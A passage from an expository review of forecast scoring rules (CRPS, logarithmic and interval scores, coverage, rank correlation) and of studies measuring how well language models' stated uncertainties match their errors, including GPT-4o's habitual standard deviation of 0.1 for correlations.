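The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, compares the whole forecast distribution with the observed value. Let F(y) be the probability that the forecast gives to values up to y. A forecaster who knew x in advance would use a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x. The CRPS is the area between the two functions after squaring the gap:

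CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

where 1{y ≥ x} is 1 if y is at least x and 0 otherwise. Gneiting and Raftery give an equivalent form that is easier to work with:

CRPS = E|X − x| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the true value, and the second rewards a wider spread.

Suppose a forecast puts half its probability on 0.4 and half on 0.6, and the true correlation is 0.1. The forecast's average distance from the truth is 0.4. Two independent draws from it differ by 0.2 half the time and otherwise agree, so they differ by 0.1 on average. The CRPS subtracts half that difference from the average distance, giving 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35. A wider forecast, split evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, is also 0.4 from the truth on average, but its draws differ more, so its CRPS is 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25, which is better because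 lower scores are better. If the truth were 0.5, the narrow forecast would score 0.05 and the wider one 0.15.

The CRPS has the same units as the quantity, and it equals the absolute error when a forecast has no spread. It rewards putting probability near the true value, even if little of it is exactly there. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) used the CRPS to evaluate distributions that language models gave for statistics about health, salaries and company finance.

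The scores don't always agree. The table below extends the example with a root-mean-square error of 0.33, assuming that the errors are normal and centred on zero. For the uniform density, it assumes that the true correlations are spread evenly from −1 to 1.

| Forecast | Coverage of 95% interval | Information content (nats) | Interval score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 45% | 4.06 | 4.89 | 0.219 |
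| σ = 0.2 | 77% | 0.67 | 2.30 | 0.195 |
| σ = 0.33 | 95% | 0.31 | 1.54 | 0.186 |
| σ = 0.4 | 98% | 0.34 | 1.65 | 0.188 |
| Uniform | 95% | 0.69 | 1.95 | 0.333 |

All three scores are lowest at σ = 0.33. But the forecast with σ = 0.1 scores much better than the uniform density on the CRPS and much worse on the other two. This is because a good centre improves the CRPS a lot, while a miss worsens it only in proportion to its distance.

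Bernardo argued that a score should count only the probability near the true value, whereas atmospheric scientists have preferred scores that also give credit for being close. The logarithmic score seems more relevant for priors, because Bayesian analysis multiplies the data's likelihood by the prior density. For someone who mainly uses the estimate and glances at its error bar, the CRPS is probably closer to the actual loss.

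### Wrong centres, wrong widths, and widths that ignore difficulty

A poor average score doesn't show what is wrong with a forecast. Suppose every estimate is 0.20 too high and the remaining errors have a standard deviation of 0.26. The root-mean-square error is again 0.33, and the best σ still scores 0.31 nats. Widening the intervals is the wrong remedy here, because subtracting 0.20 from each estimate and stating a σ of 0.26 would lower the score to 0.08.

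The average signed error, with overestimates positive and underestimates negative, shows whether the forecasts are centred too high or too low. A more informative check is to divide each forecast distribution into four parts of equal probability and count how often the true value falls in each. Renda and colleagues did this for language models. If the forecasts are correct, each quarter contains 25% of the true values. If they are too high, the lowest quarter contains more than 25%. If they are too narrow, both outer quarters do. In the example with σ = 0.1 and centred errors, each outer quarter contains 42% and each inner quarter 8%.

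To check the average width, the evaluator can divide each error by its stated standard deviation and take the root mean square of the results. Once the centres are right, this value should be about 1, but in the example it is 3.3.

Even when the centres and the average width are correct, the widths may be unrelated to the difficulty of the questions. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on the easy half of the correlations and 0.46 on the hard half. Stating 0.33 for all of them is right on average and again scores 0.31 nats. Stating 0.1 for the easy ones and 0.46 for the hard ones improves the score to −0.13.

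Gneiting and Raftery show how well coverage can hide this failure. They simulated a series in which the size of the next random step depends on the current value, and compared three methods of setting 95% intervals over 100,000 steps:

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the true spread at each step | 95.0% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Give the same interval at every step | 95.1% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
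| Minimise the average width at 95% coverage | 95.0% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The last method looks best when judged only on coverage and width. But it reduces width by shrinking the interval to a single point when the next step is most uncertain, which is when a user most needs a warning.

### Does a larger spread go with a larger error?

To test whether a model states wider spreads for harder questions, evaluators usually compute Spearman's rank correlation between the stated standard deviation and the absolute error. They rank the replies by stated standard deviation, rank them again by error, and compute the correlation between the two sets of ranks. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose four replies state standard deviations of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and their errors are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6. The ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 2, 4,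 and their correlation is 0.8.

Three of those four errors are at least twice the stated standard deviation, so the replies are overconfident despite the high correlation. Multiplying every stated standard deviation by ten would not change the ranks, so the test measures something separate from calibration. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*, a study of models that predict chemical properties. Even when the values are wrong, an analyst can use the ranking to decide which predictions to replace with measurements.

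Even a forecaster who states every standard deviation correctly won't get a rank correlation of 1, because errors are partly luck, and a very uncertain estimate can happen to be almost exact. If the true standard deviation is 0.2 for half the questions and 0.4 for the other half, this forecaster can expect a rank correlation of only 0.35. With 0.1 and 0.46, as in the example above, the expected correlation is 0.63. A correlation of 0.35 may therefore be as good as possible when the questions are similarly difficult, but mediocre when their difficulty varies more.

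Small samples and repeated values also limit the test. Busch and colleagues had 150 molecules per dataset and estimated the uncertainty of each rank correlation at about ±0.15. The models they tested typically gave only about 30 different standard deviations for the 150 molecules. Equal values share a rank, and if a model gives 0.1 every time, the rank correlation is undefined.

### Pitfalls

A few extreme misses can dominate the logarithmic score. A forecaster who correctly states σ = 0.1 averages −0.88 nats. If one of 100 replies misses by 1.0, that reply scores 48.6 nats and raises the average to −0.39. The same miss raises the average CRPS from 0.056 to only 0.065. Gneiting and colleagues describe the CRPS as the more robust of the two.

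Gneiting and Raftery's weather data show how much this can matter. Five runs of a forecasting model predicted air pressure at sea level over the Pacific Northwest, and the spread between the runs served as the stated standard deviation. Across 16,015 records the root-mean-square error was 3.30 millibars, while the typical spread was 2.13, too small by a factor of 1.55. They then looked for the multiplier that would give the best average score. The CRPS favoured 1.62 and the logarithmic score 2.41. (The improper reward, equal to the density itself, favoured 0.05, which would have made the intervals twenty times narrower.)

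The gap between 1.62 and 2.41 arises because the multiplier with the best logarithmic score is sensitive to records with very small stated spreads. Repeating the derivation above with a different σ for each record shows that this multiplier is found by dividing each error by its stated standard deviation and taking the root mean square of the results. Five runs sometimes agree closely by accident, and an ordinary error divided by the resulting tiny spread is enormous. This sensitivity is appropriate when an extreme miss would do real damage, but it is a nuisance when one typing error in the answer key can decide a comparison, so an evaluator should report the median score beside the mean.

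The values treated as true may be noisy as well. Renda and colleagues note that theirs came from finite samples. Suppose a forecaster's errors about a population value have a standard deviation of 0.05, matching its stated spread, but the estimate treated as the true value has a standard error of 0.1. The observed errors then have a standard deviation of 0.11, and the forecaster's 95% intervals contain the estimate only 62% of the time. The same noise makes little difference for a forecaster whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the standard error is known, the evaluator can subtract its square from the mean squared error before judging the stated spread.

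Stated spreads can also look right over a whole test but be wrong for groups within it. In the example of easy and hard correlations, stating 0.33 throughout gives 92% coverage overall, which looks nearly right, but coverage is 100% for the easy half and 84% for the hard half. Busch and colleagues found a similar split in a dataset of solubilities that language models had partly memorised. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, the root-mean-square error in units of the stated standard deviation was 0.42 on the 63 molecules whose published value at least one model could recall, and 1.27 on the 50 that none could. Pooling the two groups gives about 0.90, which looks like good calibration, although the stated spreads were too wide for the recalled molecules and too narrow for the others.

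## The default of 0.1: an experiment and the argument built on it

GPT-4o's standard deviations for correlations do badly on all of these measures, and most of them are 0.1. Gong and Castro Fernandez, who ran the test, concluded that the model was reporting sampling variability for an imagined table of 100 rows. Their experiment shows convincingly that the model defaults to 0.1, but it doesn't show why. If their explanation is right, GPT-4o misread the question, and a clearer one might fix the problem. But a clearer question might only produce a different default if 0.1 is just a number the model tends to write.

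### The tables and the request

Gong and Castro Fernandez, whose paper appeared at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Of their 2,096 pairs of columns, 96 came from Cause-Effect Pairs, a research collection in which one column in each pair is known to influence the other. The other 2,000 came from Kaggle, a website where people share datasets. The researchers kept only correlations that were statistically significant at the 5% level and dropped Kaggle columns with uninformative names, such as "Unnamed: 0". That left 7,045 Kaggle pairs, too many of which had extreme correlations, so they divided the range from −1 to 1 into ten equal bins and drew 200 pairs from each.

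Because of this balancing, a correlation of −0.9 is as common in the test as one of 0.1, which is unlikely to be true of the tables an analyst works with. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for the correlation alone, it did best on strong positive correlations and worst on moderately negative ones. A collection with a different mix of correlations could therefore give better or worse coverage.

Gong and Castro Fernandez prompted the model to give its confidence in its correlation as a nonzero standard deviation, which the reply template labelled "predicted uncertainty". The prompt did not mention a sample or a wider population. They then treated each reply as a normal distribution cut off at −1 and 1.

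### How the replies scored

GPT-4o wrote 0.1 in 1,552 of the 2,096 replies, or 74%. The 95% intervals contained the observed correlation only 49.1% of the time. With this many pairs, chance would typically move that figure by at most about two percentage points.

The average information content was 4.10 nats, compared with 0.69 for a uniform density from −1 to 1. The constant spread is enough to explain scores this bad, since the forecaster in the earlier example, who always states 0.1 and has a root-mean-square error of 0.33, gets similar scores of 45% and 4.06 nats. GPT-4o's estimates need not have been unusually poor, because a forecaster with errors of that size who stated a spread of 0.33 would score better than the uniform density.

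GPT-4o wrote something other than 0.1 in the remaining 544 replies, so the names and descriptions had some influence. Gong and Castro Fernandez report how the standard deviations were distributed but not how they relate to the errors, so we don't know whether those replies had larger standard deviations where the errors were larger.

### Columns with meaningless names

The researchers tested what GPT-4o predicts when it has no useful information by giving it 50 pairs of columns whose names were random strings, such as "abc123" and "xzy987". The model predicted a correlation of exactly zero for all 50 pairs and gave a standard deviation of 0.1 for 46 of them.

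Zero is a sensible estimate of the correlation between two columns that could be anything. But a standard deviation of 0.1 puts 95% of the probability between about −0.2 and 0.2, and only about a fifth of the correlations in the balanced test are in that range. Someone who guessed zero for every pair in that test would need a standard deviation of about 0.58.

GPT-4o wrote 0.1 for 74% of the pairs with real names and 92% of those with random ones, so it gave the narrow answer more often when it had less information. A forecaster who accounts for their own ignorance should do the opposite, stating a small spread for a car's horsepower and acceleration time, a larger one for two obscure columns, and the largest for columns without meaningful names.

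However, the random names may have been informative, a possibility that Gong and Castro Fernandez don't discuss. A name like "abc123" could suggest that the column holds random numbers generated for a demonstration. Two such columns would be unrelated, and their observed correlation would differ from zero only through sampling variability. If GPT-4o interpreted the names this way, 0.1 would be a fair answer for a table of 100 rows. Researchers could rule this out by stating in the prompt that the columns hold real measurements and that their names were replaced with codes.

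The 50 prompts also amount to one question asked 50 times, because the random strings differ only in ways that shouldn't matter. The agreement between the replies shows that the answer is stable, but the replies aren't 50 independent pieces of evidence about what the model assumes.

### From 0.1 to sampling variability

Gong and Castro Fernandez noticed that 0.1 fits the sampling formula for a table of 100 rows. They then asked GPT-4o to state the sample size it assumes when it estimates its uncertainty. It answered 100 in all 50 test cases. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

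1. GPT-4o writes 0.1 almost regardless of what the columns are.
2. Sampling variability gives 0.1 for unrelated columns in a table of 100 rows.
3. GPT-4o says that it assumes 100 rows.
4. Therefore GPT-4o's standard deviation describes how much the correlation would vary between samples, and leaves out the model's ignorance of the true correlation.

In the body of the paper, Gong and Castro Fernandez present the conclusion as the reason for the model's behaviour. They are more careful in the appendix, where they write that the model "may default to fixed assumptions" and that the result "suggests" sampling variability. The caution is appropriate because, even if the observations are all correct, they support the conclusion only if sampling variability explains them better than the alternatives do. One simple alternative is that the model may output 0.1 because it is a convenient small number.

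### A convenient small number

Language models tend to write round numbers. When Zou and Liu asked models for the means of regression coefficients, 98% of the answers were multiples of 0.05, and 306 sets of answers contained only 28 different values.

The request in the GPT-4o experiment may have made 0.1 especially likely, because it ruled out zero and 0.1 is the smallest positive number with one decimal place. Telling a model that the standard deviation can't be zero may also suggest that small values are normal. Gong and Castro Fernandez used the same instruction throughout, so their results can't show how much it affected the answers.

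The match with the sampling formula is weaker evidence than it appears. Every standard deviation corresponds to some sample size. If the true correlation is zero, solving 1/√(n − 1) = σ for the sample size gives

n = 1 + 1/σ²

A standard deviation of 0.05 corresponds to 401 rows, 0.2 to 26 rows and 0.3 to about 12. If GPT-4o had defaulted to 0.2, the formula would have fitted a table of 26 rows equally well. The match is striking because 0.1 corresponds to 101 rows, which is nearly a round number, but that follows from ten squared being a hundred. A model that habitually writes 0.1 would produce the same match without assuming anything about a sample.

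### What a sampling calculation would give

Strong correlations offer a better test, because a model that reported sampling variability would state smaller standard deviations for them. Gong and Castro Fernandez give the formula only for a true correlation of zero, but the general approximation gives these values:

| Estimated correlation | Sampling standard deviation with 100 rows | Rows needed for a standard deviation of 0.1 |
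|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 101 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 57 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | about 5 |

A model that writes a standard deviation of 0.1 for both an estimate of 0 and an estimate of 0.9 can't be reporting sampling variability for the same 100-row table. That standard deviation would match 100 rows for the estimate of 0 but only about five rows for the estimate of 0.9.

Rounding makes the test less decisive than it looks from the table. If GPT-4o rounds to one decimal place, any calculated value between 0.05 and 0.15 becomes 0.1. With 100 rows, the calculated value falls in that range for every correlation estimate from −0.7 to 0.7. Many of the model's estimates may have been between those limits, because when asked for the correlation alone, it tended to give values closer to zero than the observed ones. GPT-4o could therefore produce a large share of 0.1s by calculating the sampling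 variability and then rounding.

Replies with estimated correlations near −0.9 or 0.9 are the informative ones. A model that calculates sampling error should give a standard deviation of about 0.02 there, while a model that gives 0.1 out of habit should still give 0.1. Sorting the existing replies by estimated correlation would show which happened, but Gong and Castro Fernandez don't report this breakdown. Smaller standard deviations for strong correlations wouldn't prove the sampling explanation, because someone who confidently expects a correlation of 0.9 also has less room to be wrong. A standard deviation that stayed at 0.1 even for these correlations would be strong evidence against it.

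Even as a measure of sampling variability, 0.1 would be wrong for many of the tables in the test. At least 400 of the pairs had a correlation between −0.2 and 0.2, and the researchers kept only significant correlations. Under the usual test, a correlation of 0.2 is significant only if the table has at least 97 rows, and a correlation of 0.1 requires about 385. For a table of 385 rows, the sampling standard deviation is about 0.05. The prompt didn't give the number of rows, so GPT-4o would have had to guess it to calculate a sampling error.

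### Asking the model what it assumed

GPT-4o's unanimous answer of 100 is weaker evidence for the sampling explanation than it seems, because asking which sample size a model assumes presupposes that it assumes one. A hundred is a natural answer to that question even if sample size played no part in the original reply.

Zou and Liu's experiments show how readily a model can fill such a gap. They gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, regression problems with the feature names removed, and forbade it to set every mean to zero. Gemini had no basis for choosing nonzero means, but its choices were consistent. The first feature's effect was positive in all of the draws, the second's negative in 94%, the third's positive in 95%, and the fourth's negative in 83%. The signs matched the true ones 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, so the consistency was not evidence that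 Gemini knew something about these features. Similarly, the 50 answers of 100 may only show how GPT-4o responds to a question about sample size.

More generally, a language model generates an explanation of an earlier answer in the same way it generated the answer, and the explanation need not describe how that answer arose. If the conversation still contained the 0.1, the model could have worked backwards from it to 100 rows. If the researchers asked in a new conversation, the model had no record of the earlier answer. This objection is based on how language models work, not on a test of GPT-4o, but it fits the finding by Gu and colleagues that models can describe a probability distribution correctly and still fail to draw numbers from it.

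The published counts may already include four cases where GPT-4o gave 100 rows as its assumed sample size but a standard deviation other than 0.1. This holds if the researchers asked about sample size for the same 50 pairs with random names, as the matching number suggests. GPT-4o's estimate for these pairs was exactly zero, so sampling variability with 100 rows would have given 0.1. A useful control would be to ask about the sample size whenever the model writes 0.2 or 0.3. If it still answers 100, we can learn little about the standard deviation from that answer.

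### An ambiguous request

If GPT-4o's standard deviations described sampling variability, its interpretation of the request was reasonable. The request did not specify the kind of spread, and statisticians often use the standard deviation of an estimated correlation to describe how the estimate varies between samples. The coverage of 49.1% would then reflect a mismatch between the question GPT-4o answered and the one the researchers scored. The standard deviations would still be of little use to an analyst, but they would not be evidence that the model was overconfident.

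If the model states 0.1 out of habit, it didn't assess its knowledge at all. That would be harder to fix than a misunderstanding of "standard deviation", which an explanation of the term could correct.

Both explanations predict a standard deviation of 0.1 for meaningless names, and both are compatible with an answer of 100 to a question about sample size, so the published results favour neither by much. Both may also be true. Text about correlations often reports sampling errors, and a model could have learned from it that a number like 0.1 belongs next to a correlation. The habit would then come from sampling variability, even though the model assumed nothing about sample size when it answered. Gong and Castro Fernandez have established that GPT-4o had a default answer, that this default changed little with what the columns were, and that it was roughly a third of the size needed to match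 the errors.

### Newer models without feature names

Zou and Liu also removed names from their prompts, with very different results. Their models estimated regression coefficients rather than correlations. A coefficient here is the expected change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when one feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. In the version without names, Zou and Liu called the features "feature_1", "feature_2" and so on, gave each the same generic description, and replaced the description of the dataset with a sentence that had no content.

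Claude Opus 4.7 gave a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave means at or near zero on all 28 problems, with standard deviations mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. With named features, Gemini's standard deviations had averaged between 0.14 and 0.17 on three problems that Zou and Liu built from known formulas in physics and economics. These are only three of the 28 problems, but they suggest that Gemini's standard deviations roughly doubled or tripled when the names were removed. GPT-4o's standard deviations stayed at 0.1 without the names.

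Sampling variability with 100 rows can't explain these answers. For standardized features that are unrelated to each other, the standard error of a coefficient would be at most about 0.1, whether or not the features have names. A standard error of 0.5 would imply a sample of about four rows.

The wider spreads were not necessarily accurate. When a model guesses zero for every coefficient, its errors are the coefficients themselves, so the right standard deviation is their root-mean-square value. Zou and Liu's figures allow this calculation for four of the problems they gave to Claude:

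| Problem | Root-mean-square coefficient | Claude's standard deviation without names |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes progression | 0.27 | 1 |
| Test with random coefficients | 0.49 | 1 |
| California house prices (partly simulated) | 0.53 | 1 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 1.13 | 1 |

Claude's spread was about two to four times too wide on three of these problems and slightly too narrow on the fourth. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models usually got the direction of an effect right but also stated widths that were sometimes too large and sometimes too small.

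Claude's answer may be a default too. A normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is a common weak prior on standardized coefficients, and Zou and Liu use it as one of their baselines. Claude gave it on every draw, which looks more like following a convention than estimating how large the unknown coefficients might be. But this convention is cautious, and Claude answered differently when it was given names.

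The audit differs from the GPT-4o experiment in its models, quantity and request, so it is not a direct replication. Zou and Liu asked for "an informative Gaussian prior" and told the model that it did not see the dataset. A request for a prior is much less likely to elicit a standard error. The wider spreads could come from the clearer request, from newer models, or from the models having different conventions for regression coefficients and correlations.

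A replication could separate these possibilities by keeping the correlation task and swapping the wordings. Researchers would give Gong and Castro Fernandez's original request to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and ask GPT-4o for a prior on the correlation in wording like Zou and Liu's. If GPT-4o's spreads widened, the original wording was at least part of the cause. If the newer models also wrote 0.1 when given the original request, switching to a newer model would not be enough to fix the problem.

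### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The simplest experiment is to tell the model how many rows the table has. The following predictions are for an estimate of zero. The last column assumes that the model's uncertainty about the true correlation has a standard deviation of 0.3.

| Rows stated in the prompt | Sampling variability only | Habit of writing 0.1 | Sampling variability and ignorance |
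|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

If the model still wrote 0.1 for 10,000 rows, the sampling explanation would be hard to defend. A fall from 0.20 to 0.01 would be harder to interpret, since mentioning the number of rows might lead the model to use a formula it would not otherwise have used. That result would show that the model can report sampling variability, but not that it did so when the prompt left out the number of rows.

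Researchers could avoid this problem by changing the statistic instead. With 100 observations, the standard error of a proportion near one half is 0.05. For the difference between the averages of two groups of 100 people, measured in standard deviations, it is 0.14. A model that assumes samples of 100 without saying so should give roughly these values, while a model that writes 0.1 by default should give 0.1 for both. The answers would need at least two decimal places, because rounding to one could hide the difference.

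In a third experiment, the prompt could describe many tables from different places and years, all containing the same two columns, and ask how much the true correlations would differ between them. If GPT-4o had only misunderstood the original request, its standard deviations should become larger, and they should be largest for the pairs on which its estimates are worst. Researchers would need to check whether the standard deviations increase with the errors, as well as whether coverage improves. If the model merely switched from 0.1 to 0.3 for every pair, coverage would improve greatly, but an analyst still couldn't use the standard deviations to decide which estimates to distrust.

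## How narrow the intervals are across tasks and newer models

The default of 0.1 comes from testing one model, GPT-4o, on one kind of question. Other researchers have tested about thirty models on quantities ranging from the prevalence of diabetes to the solubility of molecules. Most of the stated intervals were too narrow, some by much more than GPT-4o's, but several were about right and a few were too wide.

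### Asking for more certainty

Epstein and colleagues used Fermi questions, which call for rough estimates of quantities few people have looked up, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania or how much force acts on a tennis ball served at 120 mph. The questions come from Science Olympiad, an American school competition. Their answers are whole-number exponents of ten, so 13 means 10¹³ pennies and 3 means 10³ newtons. The resulting benchmark, FermiEval, has a test set of 500 questions.

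The main models were small commercial ones from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model from xAI (Grok-3-mini in the paper's text, Grok 4 Fast in its results). The researchers asked for intervals at four levels between 90% and 99.8%. On average, the 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time. Three open models were also overconfident.

GPT-4o-mini's coverage hardly changed with the nominal confidence level. It was 63% at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. With 500 questions, chance can move each figure by about four percentage points, so the true coverage may well have been the same at all three levels.

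GPT-4o-mini seems to have written much the same interval whichever confidence level the prompt named, so an analyst gains little by asking for 99% instead of 90%. The pattern would be different if the model had understated its uncertainty by a constant factor. If its errors were normal, coverage of 63% at the 90% level would mean that its intervals were 0.55 times as wide as they should be, and the same factor would give coverage of 71% at the 95% level and 84% at the 99% level.

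The misses were also large. At the 99% level, each power of ten between the interval and the true answer adds 200 points to the interval score, and GPT-4o-mini averaged 238 points. Unless its intervals were extremely wide, the ones that missed were off by about three powers of ten on average, or a factor of a thousand. Much of this average could come from a few extreme questions, because the true answers range from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰.

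### Population statistics and the effect of model size

Larger models produce narrow intervals as well. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of people in Germany who are extremely conscientious. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest available in late 2025. The questions came from four sources, with 100 from each: a personality questionnaire, the US health survey NHANES, the NCD-RisC collection of national health statistics, and job data from Glassdoor. The researchers calculated the true values from the data and chose statistics that don't appear word for word in published sources.

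The 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning the researchers requested. Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained 42.6% of the true values, compared with 9.5% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The gap was narrower between GPT-5.2, at 20.0%, and the smaller GPT-5 models, at 14.8%.

Opus's higher coverage probably comes mostly from better estimates rather than wider intervals. Its median error was about 23% of the true value, while Haiku's was about 91%, roughly four times as large. If the errors were normal and centred on zero, Opus's 42.6% coverage would mean that its errors were about 3.5 times as large as its stated spread implied. Haiku's 9.5% coverage would mean a factor of about 16, or 4.7 times Opus's. Since Haiku's errors were about four times as large, the two models' intervals must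 have been of similar width relative to the true values. This rough calculation suggests that Opus estimated the statistics more accurately without stating much more uncertainty.

Missing answers complicate the comparison, because a model that answers only the easier questions can look more accurate than it is. Haiku gave no usable answer to a quarter of the questions, compared with under 2% for Opus. Most unusable replies were refusals or requests for clarification, which can be a sensible reaction to an obscure question. DeepSeek-Reasoner at its lowest reasoning setting was the extreme case. On 89% of the questions, it ran out of tokens before answering. Its median error on the rest was only 6%, compared with 24 to 26% at the higher settings, where it answered most or all of the questions.

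### Spreads that are about right or too wide

Some studies found wide enough spreads. Renda and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, for 178 averages. Of these, 43 came from Glassdoor, 74 from NHANES and 61 from PitchBook, a database of private companies. Most describe a narrow group of people, jobs or companies, such as US adults with diabetes and blood mercury within a certain range. The researchers chose the conditions that define each group at random, up to three at a time, so that the models would have to estimate the answer instead of recalling it. Each model had to choose a type of distribution and state its parameters.

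With a correct normal forecast, 80% of the true values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the estimate. For the best models, covering 80% of the true values took about one to three of their stated standard deviations, depending on the data source. The standard deviations were clearly too small for PitchBook, and Renda and colleagues also report overconfidence on NHANES. For Glassdoor, they were too large.

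The models' forecasts on Glassdoor were poor despite their wide spreads. Renda and colleagues compared every forecast with one based on five records drawn at random from the same group. On Glassdoor, the models' continuous ranked probability score (lower is better) was at least 2.4 times that of the five-record forecast. Overall, they estimated that a model's prior is worth about five records. The estimates from o4-mini were closer to the truth than the five-record estimates for 37% of the Glassdoor averages, 51% of those from PitchBook and 74% of those from NHANES. Against thirty records, the shares were 9%, 51% and 38%. The PitchBook share may not have fallen because a few very large companies dominate its averages, and even a sample of thirty often misses them.

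In Zou and Liu's audit of regression coefficients, coverage depended mainly on the problem. On data about diabetes progression, the 95% intervals from Claude Opus 4.7 contained all ten coefficients, and those from two smaller Gemini models contained nine each. On breast cancer diagnosis, Claude's intervals contained four of ten, and the Gemini models' contained two and one. Coverage across all the problems ranged from 10% to 100%.

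Ten coefficients are too few to make any single coverage figure reliable. Correct 95% intervals would contain all ten 60% of the time, so full coverage doesn't show that Claude's intervals were too wide. Over the four problems with published coverage, Claude's intervals contained 25 of 34 coefficients, compared with 19 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 17 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All three totals are well below the 32 expected from correct intervals. For real data, the true values are also uncertain, because Zou and Liu estimated them by fitting the full dataset.

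The newest models gave the spreads closest to correct. Busch and colleagues tested seven models from 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on laboratory measurements of molecules. In each prompt, they listed between 30 and about 1,000 molecules with their measured values, then asked for a prediction and a standard deviation for a new molecule. They defined the standard deviation so that the measured value should fall within one standard deviation of the prediction about 68% of the time.

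Busch and colleagues report the width of the spreads only for the partly memorised solubility data. With 976 example molecules in the prompt, the root-mean-square error was between 0.72 and 1.02 times the stated standard deviation. A ratio of 1 is correct, and a lower ratio means the spread is too wide. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest ratio. The 50 molecules whose value no model could recall are a better test, and their ratios ranged from 1.00 for GPT-6 Astra to 1.27 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. If the errors are normal, a ratio of 1.27 means that a 95% interval covers 88% of the values. Such intervals are too narrow, but far less so than those for population statistics.

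This result may not apply to a model given no examples. The listed measurements show how widely solubility varies, so a model given hundreds of them has a good basis for estimating its likely error. These models also have good knowledge of solubility.

Other kinds of models also give narrow spreads. Busch and colleagues trained groups of five neural networks on the same molecules and used the spread of the five predictions as a standard deviation. For one type of network, the errors were between 3.8 and 26.8 times this spread. The five networks learned from the same data, so their predictions can be close together and still be wrong.

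### Intervals in the wrong place

Coverage can also be low because the estimates are consistently too high or too low. In the tests by Hobor and colleagues, the median answer to questions about percentages in NHANES was 18.0%, but the median true value was 40.3%. Raising these estimates would help more than widening the intervals.

Renda and colleagues found the opposite error. For every model and every source, including NHANES, more than a quarter of the true values fell in the lowest quarter of the forecast distribution, so the forecasts were too high. On PitchBook, more than a quarter also fell in the highest quarter. The two studies used different questions about NHANES and found errors in opposite directions, so an analyst can't apply a correction for the direction of the error in one study to the other.

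A regression coefficient measures how a feature is related to the outcome when the other features are held fixed. Zou and Liu found that the models tended to report how each feature is related to the outcome on its own. These can differ widely. If a table lists both the radius and the perimeter of a cell, for example, either one may predict cancer well on its own, but the perimeter adds little once the radius is known. For the California house prices, the difference between the two relationships accounts for 97% of the squared error in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's estimates, and the model's intervals contained only four of the eight coefficients.

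### Whether larger spreads mark larger errors

Busch and colleagues compared the stated standard deviation with the absolute error on the three datasets that the models had not memorised. The rank correlations were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, and the highest was 0.46. These values are low, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can expect only about 0.35 when the questions are similarly difficult. Conventional statistical methods trained on the same molecules did about as well as the language models.

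A rank correlation of this size still has some practical value. In one dataset on how strongly molecules block an enzyme of the virus that causes COVID-19, keeping only the half of predictions with the smallest stated spreads typically reduced the root-mean-square error by 16 to 32%. The best conventional method achieved reductions of 33 to 51% in most of the same comparisons.

The models also tended to state a larger standard deviation when none of the 30 examples in the prompt resembled the new molecule, with a median rank correlation of −0.56 between similarity and standard deviation. A measure of missing knowledge should behave this way, but GPT-4o did the opposite when it wrote 0.1 most often for meaningless column names. However, similarity was only weakly related to the actual errors, with a median correlation of −0.21.

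The link between stated spread and error varied more in the study by Renda and colleagues. The spread was a good guide to the size of the error on NHANES, but not reliably on Glassdoor or PitchBook. The correlations differed more between data sources than between models, so a model's spreads could help identify its worst estimates in health data but not in company finances.

### Comparing the studies

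The table lists the main results by what they measure. GPT-4o's correlations are included for reference.

| Study | Quantities | Measure | Correct value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and Castro Fernandez | 2,096 correlations | Coverage of 95% intervals | 95% | 49% |
| Epstein and colleagues | 500 powers of ten | Coverage of 99% intervals | 99% | About 65% |
| Hobor and colleagues | 400 population statistics | Coverage of 95% intervals | 95% | 9–44% |
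| Zou and Liu | 34 regression coefficients | Coverage of 95% intervals, by problem and model | 95% | 10–100% |
| Renda and colleagues | 178 averages | Stated standard deviations needed to cover 80% of true values | 1.28 | About 1–3 (best models) |
| Busch and colleagues | 150 solubilities | Root-mean-square error in stated standard deviations | 1 | 0.72–1.02 |
| Busch and colleagues | 150 values in each of three other datasets | Rank correlation of spread and error | Depends on the questions | Up to 0.46 |

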